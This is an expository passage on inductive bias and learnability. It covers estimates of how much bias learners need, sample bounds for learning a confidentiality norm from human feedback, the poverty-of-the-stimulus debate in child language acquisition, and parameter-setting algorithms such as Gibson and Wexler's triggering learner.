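The judgement about the friend's salary eliminates all eight conjunctions that mention health, and the learner then needs no further bias. In the space of all rules, the same judgement settles only that one case and reduces the bias the learner still needs by one bit.

In the full example, samples help just as little if the learner considers every possible rule. To get 95 per cent of the 1,048,576 cases right, such a learner needs about 748,000 bits of bias after five samples, and still needs about 718,000 after 33,000 samples, all of different cases. Boopathy and colleagues found the same pattern with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They estimate that a learner without strong biases would need about 10^153 images to generalise, because each image gives information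 only about very similar images.

### Estimates for images and control tasks

Nobody can count the rules for classifying photographs, so Boopathy and colleagues derived an upper bound and simplified it enough to calculate. Their space contains every function of the inputs that does not vary too sharply. The bound grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, the number of independent ways in which they vary. They estimate this dimension at 14 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 27 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and 48 for ImageNet. The growth is exponential because, if a learner divides each dimension into ten parts, each extra dimension multiplies the number of regions that need an answer by ten. Similarly, each extra yes/no feature in the confidentiality example doubles the number of cases, and with it the bias that an unrestricted learner needs.

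The resulting figure for ImageNet is about 10^41 bits. The figure for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, is far higher, although its images are much simpler. The Omniglot task was to recognise characters from a new alphabet after seeing one example of each, so each input was a whole set of images. The figures for tasks that involve controlling a simulated robot are in roughly the same range as those for the image tasks.

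These numbers depend more on the size of the space than on the tasks. Boopathy and colleagues also calculated the figure for a version of ImageNet in which the right answer is zero for every picture. With the same space, this task needed exactly as many bits as the real ImageNet, and so did a version with a random target function. When they shrank the space to fit the zero task, the figure fell to zero. Likewise, in the small confidentiality example, if every rule counts equally, the five samples leave 12 bits to find, regardless of whether the target is a sensible norm or an arbitrary list.

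Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, therefore made the choice of space explicit and replaced the upper bound with an estimate from random samples of rules. They drew many rules fitted to the training data and measured each one's error on new cases. Few or none met the target, so they fitted a chi-squared curve to the errors and used its tail to estimate how rare such a rule would be. They did this for two spaces. One was a kernel space, a very flexible family of smooth functions, from which they drew 100,000 rules. The other was neural networks with nine hidden layers, of which they trained 100 from different random starting points.

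| Task | Upper bound from the 2023 method | Kernel space | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.4 × 10^9 bits | 29 bits | 1.0 bit |
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10^16 bits | 2,568 bits | 37.6 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10^32 bits | 2,670 bits | 327.3 bits |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10^145 bits | 2,857 bits | 1,925.6 bits |

The pendulum and Omniglot tasks differed somewhat between the two papers, but not enough to explain gaps this large. Most of the difference comes from the method and the choice of space. About half of the trained networks would balance the pendulum well enough, and about one in 200 billion would reach the very low error set for MNIST. The networks' advantage over the kernel space is the bias that comes from using a neural network at all. One possible source is the networks' tendency to favor short descriptions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that Mingard and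 colleagues also found this tendency in 2025. The advantage is much smaller on Omniglot. Plain networks have no built-in assumption that the new image relates to its answer as the example images relate to theirs.

The later figures deserve caution too. An estimate of 1,926 bits from 100 networks depends entirely on the fitted curve holding far beyond the observed data. The kernel figures barely rise between MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the estimated intrinsic dimension almost doubles. The order of the tasks is the same in both papers, but the exponential growth comes from the 2023 formula, and the 2024 estimates don't clearly confirm it.

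A single number also doesn't show what kind of bias a learner has. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such measures can't be used to compare explanations of how the bias arises. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) proposes a measure of the mismatch between a learner's bias and the task, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. However, the measure's theoretical link to earlier work on bias and data requirements is unclear.

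No one seems to have published an estimate of this kind for a norm. Researchers could attempt one by training many reward models on the same feedback from different random starting points and counting how many apply the norm correctly to new cases. The estimate would depend heavily on which new cases they chose to test.

### When the assumptions fail

The sample bounds in this section assume that the judged cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle in use. If they don't, a low training error guarantees little about the error in use. Suppose a rule is wrong in 5 per cent of training cases, and all its mistakes concern written messages to relatives. If such messages are ten times as common in real use, the error rises to 50 per cent. In the analysis by Boopathy and colleagues, the upper bound on the bias needed also increases as the training and test distributions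 differ more.

A low average error can hide serious failures even when the distributions match. If 1 per cent of cases involve a breach of confidence, a rule that permits everything has an error of 1 per cent and meets the 5 per cent target. To guarantee that the learner gets 95 per cent of the breaches right, developers would have to set ε at 0.0005. The bound for conjunctions then rises from 500 samples to about 50,000, more than InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts. Developers can reduce the number of samples needed by showing judges more possible breaches.

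The samples must also be independent. The 36 pairs from a single InstructGPT ranking of nine answers all share one prompt, so they provide less information than 36 pairs from different prompts.

The formula also assumes that the true norm is in the hypothesis space. If the space contains only conjunctions of at most two conditions, it has 801 rules, and the formula gives 194 samples. But the intended norm has three conditions, so every rule in the space is wrong in at least 12.5 per cent of the 20-feature cases if all cases are equally likely. More samples will not help. They will eventually contradict every rule in the space, and a learner that requires a perfect fit will have none left to choose.

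The learner can instead pick the rule with the fewest mistakes, but it then needs more data to tell a slightly better rule from a slightly worse one. The number of samples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Estimating the error of every conjunction on 20 features to within five percentage points takes about 5,100 samples, ten times the earlier figure. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the choice of space as a trade-off, since a simpler space carries stronger assumptions and may contain fewer good rules. Whether it contains a good one has to be judged informally from the problem, because the bounds don't determine it.

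The formula for finite spaces also assumes that the labels are correct. If each label has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the true norm has about a four-in-a-million chance of agreeing with all 244 samples in the table, so a learner that discards any rule that disagrees with a label will almost certainly discard the true norm.

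## Do the sentences children hear underdetermine their grammar?

Children learn the rules of their language from a limited sample, very roughly 10 to 50 million words by the age of five. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that these words fit more than one grammar, so children must have a bias that picks out the right one. He called this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, describe the argument as essentially the problem of induction. The unjudged cases in the confidentiality example pose the same problem. Chomsky also claimed, more controversially, that part of the bias is specific to language.

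### The steps of the argument

Gold's theorem is about whole classes of languages, but this argument takes one piece of grammar at a time. Lasnik and Lidz credit its layout to a 2002 paper by Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, who doubted that it worked:

1. Speakers know a particular rule of their grammar.
2. The sentences children hear fit that rule, but also fit others.
3. Some possible evidence would separate the right rule from its rivals.
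4. Children don't get that evidence.
5. Therefore something in the learner, not her experience, determines which rule she adopts.

Pearl, in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, stresses that children also reliably arrive at the same rule. If children chose different rules that fit the sentences they heard, there would be much less to explain.

Pearl also warns that a prior bias need not be innate. A child may have acquired it from what she heard earlier, much as a pretrained model acquires biases before it gets any feedback. Explaining that earlier learning eventually requires something innate, because a kitten that hears the same sentences never learns to talk. But the innate part could be a general ability to learn, with no knowledge of grammar.

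Pearl describes modelling work by Kirby that offers an explanation, other than coincidence, for why children have the right bias. When the sentences children hear fit more than one version of a rule, they adopt the version that suits their bias and later speak that way to their own children. Over generations, the language comes to fit that bias. If human norms developed in the same way, they would be easy for people to learn, but a network with different biases would not have this advantage.

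### Two rules for asking a question

The standard example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "is" to the front. A child could infer from this a linear rule, "move the first auxiliary in the sentence", or a structural rule, "move the auxiliary of the main clause". The two rules give different results only when the subject contains an auxiliary.

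| Statement | Linear rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| The man is happy. | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
| The man who is tall is happy. | Is the man who tall is happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |
| The boy who has talked can read. | Has the boy who talked can read? | Can the boy who has talked read? |

To apply the structural rule, a child has to treat "the man who is tall" as a single unit, while the linear rule only requires her to find the first auxiliary. Chomsky claimed that no human language has rules that ignore phrases, although he pointed out that such rules are no more complex than rules that use phrases and may look simpler. A general preference for simple rules therefore wouldn't explain why children choose the structural rule, just as it didn't select the confidentiality norm over the health rule.

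Chomsky predicted that a child who had never heard a decisive example would still get the question right the first time. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this in 1987 by getting young children to ask such questions, and the results only partly bore it out. Children aged about three to four and a half got 38 per cent right, and older ones, up to nearly six, got 80 per cent right. Their mistakes are more informative than their scores. Children often said things like "Can the boy who has talked can read?", which puts the correct auxiliary at the front but also leaves it in its old position. Mistakes that follow the linear rule were very rare, although later researchers found a few.

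### How often do children hear the decisive sentences?

Pullum and Scholz disputed the fourth step. They found decisive questions in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and, arguably, in speech to children. Questions other than yes/no questions can also contradict the linear rule. In "How could anyone that was awake not hear that?", "could" has moved, but "was", which would come first in the corresponding statement, has not.

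Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied in the same year that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the sentences addressed to children are of this kind. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) found 0.22 per cent in a mixture of speech and simple written texts, using a deliberately broad search that picked up some irrelevant sentences. Ten million words of such text contain about 1.4 million sentences, so fewer than 1,400 would be decisive at Legate and Yang's rate, or about 3,100 at the higher rate.

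Even the lower figure allows for hundreds of examples. If a learner were choosing only between the two rules and trusted everything she heard, a single example would be enough. But speech contains errors, and a child may not yet be able to analyse a complicated sentence. Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, point out that counting can mislead in both directions, because a learner might dismiss a few decisive sentences as noise or might work out the rule from sentences that nobody counted.

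### Learning that language has structure

In 2011 Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier showed how other sentences could help. They gave a Bayesian learner a set of candidate grammars, some linear and some hierarchical, with phrases inside phrases. They also gave it sentences spoken to a child, with each word replaced by its part of speech. Like Horning's learner, it scored the grammars using a prior that favoured short ones.

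The learner selected a hierarchical grammar over a linear one. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use that description wherever a noun phrase occurs, but a linear grammar has to either repeat the description for each position or allow many sentences that nobody says. The learner had no built-in preference for hierarchy, and it didn't need decisive questions to find the hierarchical grammar.

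Perfors and her colleagues, however, supplied the hierarchical grammars that their learner could choose. Lasnik and Lidz object to a similar Bayesian account of how children learn about pronouns because the learner must already be able to formulate hierarchical rules and recognise the relevant structures in what it hears. The work by Perfors and her colleagues therefore weakened the case for an innate preference for hierarchical grammars, but not for an innate ability to represent phrases. Their learner also chose a grammar for sentences, not a rule connecting questions with statements, so a child who knows that English has phrases would still have to learn which auxiliary moves to form a question.

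Pronouns show why the amount of indirect evidence matters. "He" can refer to the Ninja Turtle in "While he was dancing, the Ninja Turtle ate pizza" but not in "He ate pizza while the Ninja Turtle was dancing". Crain and Cecile McKee found in 1985 that children as young as three know this, although nobody tells them which meanings are impossible. By the size principle, a child could learn the restriction from never hearing sentences like the second used with that meaning.

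Nina Kazanina and Colin Phillips tried to test this with Russian-speaking children. Russian has the same ban, which appears to be universal, and another of its own that applies to some clauses meaning "while". Three-year-olds obeyed the universal ban but not the Russian one, which children had learned by the age of five. This suggests that the universal ban is innate. But as Lasnik and Lidz note, children might learn it sooner simply because they hear more sentences that bear on it.

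### Experiments on networks

Researchers can train a neural network on English with certain sentences removed, which nobody can do when bringing up a child. Warstadt and Bowman (2022) explain what such experiments, called ablations, can prove in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*. The researcher removes something that might help the learner, such as a bias towards hierarchy or a type of sentence, and tests whether the learner still acquires the rule.

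If the network succeeds without the help and has no other advantage over a child, a child doesn't need that help either. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network also lacks other things children have, such as sight, tone of voice and conversation, any of which might have made up for the missing help. To show that children need the help, researchers would have to give a network every other advantage children have and then see it fail. Taking advantages away from a network is much easier, so in practice successes are more informative.

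If a network succeeds without a particular bias, children may be able to do without it too. But Warstadt and Bowman say the bias may still be innate, because a child who starts with useful knowledge doesn't have to spend time acquiring it. A successful network also has biases of its own, which researchers don't fully understand, and its success shows only that those biases were enough.

The size of the training set also matters. In 2020 Warstadt, Bowman and colleagues pretrained language models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with a model trained on about 30 billion. The models learned to represent structural features of sentences from small amounts of text, but only the largest training set produced a model that fairly regularly preferred structural rules to superficial ones. That set was some 300 times what a ten-year-old has heard, so the result is no evidence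 that a child could acquire the preference from her own input.

### Networks trained on speech to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) used more realistic data. They took 9.6 million words from transcripts of adults talking to North American children, left out what the children said, and trained neural networks on 90 per cent of the rest. That amount is near the low end of what American children hear by the age of three. Some of the networks were LSTMs, which process a sentence word by word and keep a running summary, and others were transformers, the design behind current language models. Neither kind has a built-in bias towards hierarchy.

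In the first experiment, the researchers trained networks to predict the next word. They then took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", made six possible questions from each, and checked which one a network gave the highest probability. The correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second-rarest choice. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copies the first auxiliary to the front but deletes the main one. Only about 27 per cent of choices were fully consistent with a structural rule, even counting children's typical mistake of leaving the main auxiliary in both positions.

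In the second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs taken from speech to children. They almost always got the first word right on new pairs of the same sort, but on sentences where the two rules produce different questions, they followed the linear rule more often than the structural one. Pretraining on all the child-directed speech made the LSTMs follow the structural rule slightly more often and the transformers less often.

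These results refute the idea that any learner good at predicting ordinary speech will generalise as children do. Yedetore and colleagues also think the results make it more likely that learners need a hierarchical bias, since these networks are the best general-purpose learners of text available. By Warstadt and Bowman's logic, the evidence for that is weak because the networks had no access to meaning, tone of voice or the things people were talking about, all of which may give clues to how words group into phrases.

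### Failures with far more data

A network's failure is harder to blame on too little data if the network was trained on much more text than any child hears. Lan and colleagues tested seven models trained on the equivalent of 10 months to 36,540 years of a child's exposure to language. They were replying to Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy, who had concluded that networks learn how English uses words like "who" without any bias specific to language.

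Normally "who" stands in for something missing later in the sentence, as in "I know who you talked with yesterday". Lan and colleagues chose constructions in which one missing item requires another. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" isn't. They counted a success whenever a model gave the grammatical next word, here "soon", a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, "you", no matter how small the difference.

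GPT-3 passed on 71.6 per cent of these sentences and on 40.9 per cent of sentences with a parasitic gap, a related construction, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". No other model exceeded 30.1 per cent on the first type or 18.1 per cent on the second. This version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, had received further training after pretraining, so even its scores don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

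The models may have learned the construction but still given "you" a higher probability than "soon" because "you" is generally a likelier word. Lan and colleagues therefore also checked whether "soon" became more likely, relative to "you", when the sentence started with "I know who" than when it started with "I know that" and had a name in the first gap. GPT-3 and GPT-J, the two models with the most training data, did well on this test. GPT-2 scored below 80 per cent after the equivalent of 730 years of language exposure.

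The models might have failed because they learn poorly rather than because the text lacked evidence. To test this, Lan and colleagues retrained a transformer on Wikipedia with 200 extra sentences containing the two constructions. On the more forgiving test, its score rose from 56.7 to 97.2 per cent for sentences like the one about meeting and annoying, and from 14.4 to 65.5 per cent for parasitic gaps. On the original test, the scores remained low, at 35.8 and 5.3 per cent respectively.

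This suggests that the shortage of examples was part of the problem, but the evidence comes from a single training run. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences but also began "I know who John", as the test sentences did, so some of the gain may come from learning that wording. Lan and colleagues call their own support for the poverty argument tentative. The case against Wilcox and colleagues is stronger, because these models didn't acquire the full pattern from a realistic amount of text.

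### Removing the decisive sentences

Yang and colleagues combined several of these disputes in one test, POSH-Bench. It covers yes/no questions, the restrictions on "who" and "what", what words like "herself" refer to, and the contraction "wanna". Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a network passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

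The researchers trained networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, to match what children hear. They made two versions of each dataset, one with and one without the sentences that settle the grammar of questions and of "herself". They also trained networks on Wikipedia and on a collection of 100 million words that resembles what children hear. The table gives the transformers' percentage scores on yes/no questions.

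| Training text | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-like, decisive sentences removed | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | not trained |
| Child-like, decisive sentences kept | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Wikipedia | 61.0 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

Removing the decisive sentences made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers trained without them on only 10 million words still scored above chance on all four phenomena. On yes/no questions, though, the transformers scored less than six points above chance, and more data didn't widen the margin. They had barely learned the rule, so their scores can't show that the decisive sentences are unnecessary for learning it.

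The results for "herself" are a better test. Transformers trained on 50 million words scored 65.1 per cent without decisive sentences and 62.1 per cent with them. Most of this score came from sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", on which they scored about 80 per cent. But a linear rule that picks the nearest noun also gives the right answer in that example. The transformers were at chance on sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

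Yang and colleagues write that child-like text was more effective than Wikipedia for questions, but Wikipedia did better in their own scores at every size. Its sentences average about 23 words, against seven or eight in the child-like text, and may contain more clues to structure. Networks trained on far more text do learn the rule. GPT-2 scored 78.7 per cent, and when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 directly which sentence was grammatical, it got at least 96.8 per cent right on each type of question.

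Children improve faster than transformers. Between the ages of four and six, their scores on words like "herself" rise from about 58 to 89 per cent, while transformers reached only 73 per cent after 100 million words. The comparison is rough, because children are tested by having them act out sentences or answer questions, whereas transformers are scored on the probabilities they give to sentences.

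Yang and colleagues added biases to small transformers trained on 10 million words. They first trained some on strings of nested brackets, steered the attention of others towards the grammatical structure of each sentence, and made others concentrate on recent words early in training. The structural bias helped most on broad tests of grammar. The gains on POSH-Bench were smaller. Steering attention helped with questions and "herself", while brackets combined with the focus on recent words helped with the restrictions on "who" and "what". A general bias towards structure therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will find a particular structural rule.

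### The same argument for other rules

To make a poverty argument about any learner of rules, a researcher must name a rival to the intended rule, count the examples on which the two disagree, and observe which rule the learner adopts. For the confidentiality norm, one rival permits breaches made in writing to relatives. If all cases with 20 features were equally common, the two rules would disagree on one case in 32, so about 1,000 of 33,000 judged cases would be decisive. If decisive cases were as rare as the decisive sentences in Legate and Yang's study, there would be fewer than 33, and some of those would be misjudged.

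Finding out which rule the model has adopted requires testing it on decisive cases, because the count shows only whether the feedback could have settled which rule was right. The test should allow for more than one rival rule. The most common answer from Yedetore and colleagues' networks followed neither of the two rules that linguists had debated. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks nearly always put the same word first, wherever it appeared in the statement. Similarly, a reward model could learn to mark down answers containing the word "diagnosis", and a test comparing only the confidentiality norm with the health rule might never reveal this.

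## How far do principles and parameters cut the search for a grammar?

Around 1980, Noam Chomsky and other linguists developed principles and parameters, a theory of the bias that lets children learn grammar. Principles are rules that every human language obeys, so children don't have to learn them. Parameters are switches with a few possible settings, usually two, and each child sets them from what she hears. Dupre explains in *Innateness and Language* that in Chomsky's earlier theory, a child had to search a vast space of possible rules for a set that could produce the sentences around her. With parameters, she only has to choose among a finite number of ready-made grammars.

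### One switch for many constructions

The usual example is the order of heads and complements. The head of a phrase is the word that gives the phrase its type, such as the verb in a verb phrase, and the complement is whatever completes the phrase, such as the verb's object. English puts heads before their complements, and Japanese puts them after. The right-hand column of the table gives the Japanese order in English words.

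| Head and complement | Head first (English) | Head last (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | ate the fish | the fish ate |
| Preposition and noun | from Tokyo | Tokyo from |
| Noun and its complement | pictures of Tokyo | Tokyo of pictures |
| "That" and a clause | that Taro left | Taro left that |

If one parameter controls all four constructions, a child who has heard a few verbs with their objects also knows where prepositions go. If she had to learn each order separately, she would need evidence about every construction and would have to choose among 16 combinations instead of two.

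Pearl and Lidz (2011) point out that evidence for a parameter can also come from any construction that depends on it. This offers an answer to the poverty of the stimulus, because a learner who rarely hears the decisive sentences for one construction can set the parameter from common sentences of another kind. *Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain* (2025) describes a formal model in which short examples settle the grammar of sentences of any length, on the assumption that a long sentence is acceptable whenever all its parts up to a certain size are.

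### Searching a small space

Gibson and Wexler (1994), in *Triggers*, note that 40 two-valued parameters give 2^40 grammars, or about a trillion. The formula for finite hypothesis spaces, which gave 476 labelled samples for 30 parameters, shows that 615 would be enough for 40, but a child can't check a trillion grammars against every sentence she hears.

Gibson and Wexler studied a simple method that avoids this, the triggering learning algorithm. It has four steps:

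1. Start with any combination of settings.
2. Listen to a sentence.
3. If the current grammar can produce the sentence, change nothing.
4. If it can't, pick one parameter at random and flip it. Keep the change if the new grammar can produce the sentence, and otherwise undo it. Then return to step 2.

The learner uses only positive examples, tries only one new grammar per sentence, and doesn't have to remember earlier sentences. Gibson and Wexler proved that it will eventually find the right grammar if, for every wrong grammar, there is a sentence that can lead the learner to correct one of the wrong settings. They call such a sentence a trigger.

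They then tested whether triggers always exist, using three parameters. One sets whether the subject comes first or last, and another sets whether the object comes before or after the verb. These give four basic word orders: SVO (subject, verb, object, as in English), SOV, VOS and OVS. The third parameter, verb-second, moves the verb to second place in main clauses, as in German, where "Yesterday Hans bought the book" becomes "Yesterday bought Hans the book". The three parameters define eight grammars. Each grammar produces 12 simple sentence patterns if verb-second is off and 18 if it is on.

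Suppose the learner is learning English but has the settings for VOS with verb-second. This grammar can produce half of the English patterns, including "John ate an ice-cream", because verb-second can put the subject at the front. It can't produce "Yesterday John ate an ice-cream", in which the verb comes third, so the learner tries flipping a parameter. If it turns verb-second off, the subject has to come last, and if it flips either of the other two parameters, the verb still has to come second. None of the three changes lets the grammar produce the sentence, so the learner undoes whichever one it tried. The same happens with every other English pattern that its grammar can't produce. To reach English, the learner would have to flip two parameters at once, which the algorithm doesn't allow.

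Of the 56 ways to pair a starting grammar with a different target, Gibson and Wexler's computer search found six in which no sequence of sentences leads the learner from the start to the target. The targets in those pairs were SVO, SOV and OVS, all without verb-second, so the problem affects some of the world's most common word orders. None of the eight grammars is a safe starting point for every target.

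### The learner as a Markov chain

Berwick and Niyogi (1996), in *Learning from Triggers*, showed that the problem was worse than this. They treated the learner as a Markov chain whose states are the eight grammars, which means that the probability of each move depends only on the learner's current grammar. The probability of moving to a neighbouring grammar is the share of the target's sentences that the new grammar can produce and the old one can't, divided by three because the learner picks one of three parameters to flip.

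A learner that starts at VOS without verb-second can't produce any of the 12 English patterns. Flipping the subject parameter takes it to English, which accounts for all 12, so it makes this move with probability 1/3 after each sentence. Flipping verb-second takes it to the grammar it can't escape. That grammar accounts for six of the 12 patterns, so this move has probability 6/12 × 1/3, or 1/6. The learner is therefore twice as likely to reach English as to get stuck, and in the long run it fails one time in three.

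Gibson and Wexler had counted this starting point as safe because a path to English exists. Berwick and Niyogi pointed out that the learner might not take that path, and raised the number of problem pairs from six to 12. The table shows how each wrong grammar fares when the target is English and all 12 patterns are equally common. The last two columns are calculated from Gibson and Wexler's lists of patterns.

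| Starting grammar | Settings that differ from English | English patterns it can produce | Chance of never reaching English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO with verb-second | 1 | 6 of 12 | 0% |
| SOV | 1 | 2 of 12 | 0% |
| VOS | 1 | 0 of 12 | 33% |
| SOV with verb-second | 2 | 3 of 12 | 0% |
| VOS with verb-second | 2 | 6 of 12 | 100% |
| OVS | 2 | 0 of 12 | 60% |
| OVS with verb-second | 3 | 3 of 12 | 100% |

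Berwick and Niyogi give a lower figure for OVS, 40 per cent in their text and 33 per cent in their table, but the patterns imply 60 per cent. Whichever figure is right, a grammar with few wrong settings does not necessarily produce sentences like those of English. The VOS grammar has one wrong setting and shares no sentence patterns with English, while VOS with verb-second has two wrong settings, shares half the patterns and is a dead end.

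Berwick and Niyogi also used the Markov chain to calculate how many sentences learning takes. The average was 35 for the three-parameter system when all patterns are equally common. *A language learning model for finite parameter spaces* (Niyogi and Berwick, 1996) reports an average of between 100 and 150 for more realistic mixtures of sentences. The learner needs this many mostly because of how it searches. If it kept all eight grammars in mind and ruled out each one that failed to produce a sentence it heard, it would have a 97 per cent chance of identifying English after five sentences. However, it would have to check every grammar, which would be impractical if there were a trillion of them.

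Removing some of the triggering algorithm's restrictions helps in the small system. When a sentence doesn't fit, a learner can jump to another grammar at random, without checking whether the new one is any better. Berwick and Niyogi found that this was faster than the triggering algorithm and never got stuck, but warned that the speed might depend on the choice of parameters. With 40 parameters, a learner that jumped to any grammar at random would need about a trillion jumps, on average, to land on the right one.

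Gibson and Wexler preferred a different remedy, in which children start with verb-second off and can't turn it on until they have had time to set the other parameters. Berwick and Niyogi showed that this leaves some chance of failure, which shrinks as the waiting time grows. Gibson and Wexler also mentioned in a footnote that correction would remove every dead end. If a child whose grammar had VOS order and verb-second said "An ice-cream ate John" and somebody corrected her, she could turn verb-second off to rule the sentence out. They gave correction little weight because children, unlike a model trained on feedback, don't reliably get it.

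### Ambiguous sentences

Many sentences don't show which setting is right. Five of the eight grammars can produce subject-verb-object order. Gibson and Wexler found no pattern in their system that reveals a parameter's setting regardless of how the others are set. Prickett and colleagues (2019) note that even simple parameter systems include languages in which every sentence is ambiguous.

In *Disambiguating Syntactic Triggers*, Sakas and Fodor looked for unambiguous sentences in a larger set of artificial languages, which Wexler describes as a system of 13 parameters. Thirteen binary parameters allow at most 8,192 grammars. Sakas and Fodor wanted a learner that sets a parameter only when a sentence settles it, without guessing. At first, almost a third of the parameters had no unambiguous trigger in at least some of the languages where they mattered. After adding ways to resolve the ambiguity,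 such as conditional triggers, they found a trigger for every setting that the learner didn't already have by default. They acknowledge that showing children could learn this way would take more work.

Conditional triggers also matter for teaching. If a learner can interpret one judgement only after settling another question, it may learn more from the same judgements in one order than in another.

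### Learning by degrees

Ted Briscoe's *Co-evolution of Language and of the Language Acquisition Device* (1997) repeats an objection that there is no evidence that children move at random between neighbouring grammars and return to ones they have already tried. A learner that trusts every sentence is also easily misled by slips of the tongue.

Charles Yang's variational learner, which he set out in his 2002 book *Knowledge and Learning in Natural Language*, gives each grammar a probability and adjusts these probabilities gradually. It is one of the models he reviews in Yang (2018), in *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition*. For each sentence, the learner picks a grammar at random according to the current probabilities. If the grammar it picked has probability p, and γ (gamma) is a small learning rate, then

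- if the grammar can produce the sentence, p rises to p + γ(1 − p);
- if it can't, p falls to (1 − γ)p.

The other probabilities change so that the total remains 1. Suppose a child starts with equal probabilities for head-first and head-last grammars, and γ is 0.1. If she hears "ate the fish" and picks the head-first grammar, its probability rises to 0.55. If she picks the head-last grammar, it fails and its probability drops to 0.45, which also leaves the head-first grammar at 0.55. After 22 such sentences, the probability of the head-first grammar passes 95 per cent. If both grammars can produce a sentence, whichever one she picks is rewarded, and on average the probabilities stay the same. The speed of learning therefore depends on how often she hears sentences that only one of the grammars can produce.

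A single misleading sentence can shift a probability by at most a tenth. But if 5 per cent of sentences wrongly favour the head-last grammar and the rest favour the head-first one, the learner's probability for the head-first grammar hovers around 95 per cent, so it keeps using the wrong grammar about one time in twenty.

A learner can't keep a trillion probabilities either. *Stable variation in multidimensional competition* (2020) describes Yang's proposal that it keep one for each parameter, or 40 in total. But when a sentence doesn't fit, the learner can't tell which setting was wrong. A naive learner raises the probabilities of all its current settings after a success and lowers them all after a failure. This works if having more settings right makes success more likely. The table above shows that it may not, since VOS has two of its three settings right but can't produce any English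 pattern.

### How many exceptions a rule can have

English-speaking children learn to add "-ed" for the past tense despite exceptions such as "went" and "ate". Yang proposes in his tolerance principle, the subject of his 2016 book *The Price of Productivity*, that a child keeps a rule over N items if it has at most N/ln N exceptions. A child who knows 100 verbs can keep a rule with 21 irregular ones, because 100/ln 100 is about 21.7. With 22, she would memorise the verbs instead. The limit is 4 exceptions among 10 items and 144 among 1,000, so a rule can have proportionally more exceptions when the vocabulary is small.

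Yang derives the formula from an argument about speed. He assumes that a speaker checks the exceptions one by one, most common first, before applying the rule. If there are too many exceptions, looking up every word in a list would be quicker. The two methods take the same time at roughly N/ln N exceptions if word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on.

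Unlike a learner that demands a perfect fit, a learner like this can keep a rule that a few mistaken labels contradict, but it may also keep a bad rule. In the confidentiality example, the norm forbids one case in eight. Among 100 different cases picked at random, "pass on anything" would have about 12 or 13 exceptions, well below the limit of 21. The learner would adopt this rule and memorise the breaches it had seen. The exceptions wouldn't exceed the limit, N/ln N, until the learner had seen about 3,000 cases. The principle concerns how efficiently a speaker can store and use a rule, so it doesn't ensure that the rule is right for unjudged cases.

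### Objections to parameters

The number of proposed parameters has grown, and researchers have listed more than 50 for noun phrases alone. The increase requires few additional samples, since the earlier formula gives only about 920 for 62 two-way parameters. It affects the search more, especially if one parameter's setting determines whether another applies. Crisma, Guardiano and Longobardi (2020) argue that a learner can set parameters from a limited core of positive examples, without any innate list of the options. But critics later calculated that, in one network of 62 parameters, a learner would make trillions of failed attempts before setting some of them.

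A more damaging objection is that constructions that one parameter should cover often differ in word order. German puts verbs after their objects in clauses like "that Hans the book buys", but puts "that" before the clause. Gibson and Wexler therefore had to treat the position of "that" separately from that of the verb. They add that, in the worst case, every type of head may need its own two word-order parameters. A parameter that covers only one construction is no better than a separate rule, and a child can set it only from examples of that construction.

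Some linguists accept this and look for patterns among smaller parameters. *An algorithm for lexicocentric parameter acquisition* discusses a proposal in which the learner first assumes that a property holds for the largest possible class of heads, and divides the class only when the evidence requires it. German would take more steps to learn than Japanese, but a child would still generalise from few examples where possible. However, positive examples may never correct an early guess that is too broad, which is known as the subset problem.

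The theory also has to explain where the innate content came from. Dupre describes a trade-off in which evolution has to explain whatever children don't have to learn. Children born with a full list of parameters already know, in a sense, every possible language. Human language is fairly recent in evolutionary terms, and it is hard to see what advantage there would be in being born knowing that the head of a phrase can come first or last.

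Partly for this reason, many linguists moved in the 1990s to Chomsky's Minimalist Program, which tries to reduce the innate part of grammar to little more than Merge, an operation that joins two expressions into a larger one. As Dupre notes, these linguists still have to show that this smaller innate part can explain what the older theories did. Others keep parameters but treat them as the choices the principles leave open, so nothing innate has to specify them. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with evolution but removes some of the guidance that made learning fast.

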